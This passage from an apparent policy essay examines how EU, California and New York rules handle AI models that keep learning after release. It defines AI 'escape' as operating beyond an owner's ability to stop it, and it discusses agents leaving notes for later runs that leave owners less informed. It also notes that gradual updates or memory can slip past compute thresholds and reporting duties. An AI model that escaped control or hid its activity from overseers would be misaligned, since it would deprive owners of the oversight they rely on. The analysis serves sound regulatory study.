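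Escape should be defined by loss of control, and the definition needs to specify whose control matters and set a time limit. One workable definition is that an AI system has escaped from a named person or company if it keeps operating without permission and they can't stop it within 24 hours of finding out. By this standard, the agent on the rented server has escaped from the purchasing firm but not from the model's provider.

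The notes an agent leaves for its later runs don't fit the definition of theft or escape well. Nobody has stolen anything, and an owner who finds the notes can usually delete them, so they aren't an escape. The harm is that the owner knows less about what its agents are doing. California's deception clause comes closest to covering this, but it requires a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and an agent that openly leaves a note in a folder nobody reads may not have deceived anyone.

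### Rules for a model that keeps changing

In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, an article in the legal publication Lawfare, law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues that rules built around a finished product will struggle with models that learn in use. The EU and California both decide which models to regulate by the computing power used in training, as a rough guide to their capability. That figure becomes less reliable if a model gains abilities from its users after release. If a model learns separately from each user, there could be "at least as many models as there are users", and an audit before release would not describe any of them.

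Wilf-Townsend also expects it to be hard to decide who is to blame. Suppose a developer carefully trains a model not to discriminate, and a software company adapts it for insurers. An insurance agent then uses it for months and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but knows the least about AI, and the developer, who knows the most, had no part in it. Regulating companies instead of models doesn't solve this, because the important changes happen after the model has left the regulated company.

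Much of the law already allows for models that change. California and New York count later training towards the 10²⁶-operation threshold. If a model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train and its developer adds 10²³ a day, it reaches the threshold after 100 days. A developer must also publish a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified" version. In the EU, a developer's later changes are part of the same model's lifecycle and never create a new model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), so the developer can't avoid its duties by retraining. The code requires developers to update their risk report if a model's abilities or tendencies change materially. If the change is deliberate, they must update the report before customers get the new version.

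Older laws fill some of the gaps, and the RAISE Act expressly leaves them in force. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports the state laws, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

This reply is mostly right about theft by people. Someone who breaks in and copies a memory store breaks several laws, whether or not the system is still learning. The reply is much weaker for gradual change, because the words "material" and "substantial" make it easy for a developer to judge each update separately. In the earlier example, a model's refusal rate falls by 0.05 percentage points every five hours, and no single update looks material. The EU code requires a new report at least every six months for a company's most capable models, but by then the rate could have fallen from 98%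 to about 54%. The code also calls for lighter tests in between, which would probably reveal the decline sooner if they compared the model with the version originally approved.

Wilf-Townsend's insurance example shows a gap in the EU's rules. A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵, which a customer using 10²¹ operations a day would take 27 years to reach. Yet researchers made GPT-4o hostile with 6,000 training examples, so behaviour can change badly with a tiny fraction of that compute.

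Wilf-Townsend treats memory features as a partial substitute for continual learning and focuses mainly on weights that change in use. Memory already raises the same problem. An agent that gets much better at a dangerous task by writing and rereading its own notes uses no training compute, so it could keep improving indefinitely without getting closer to a compute threshold in California, New York or the EU.
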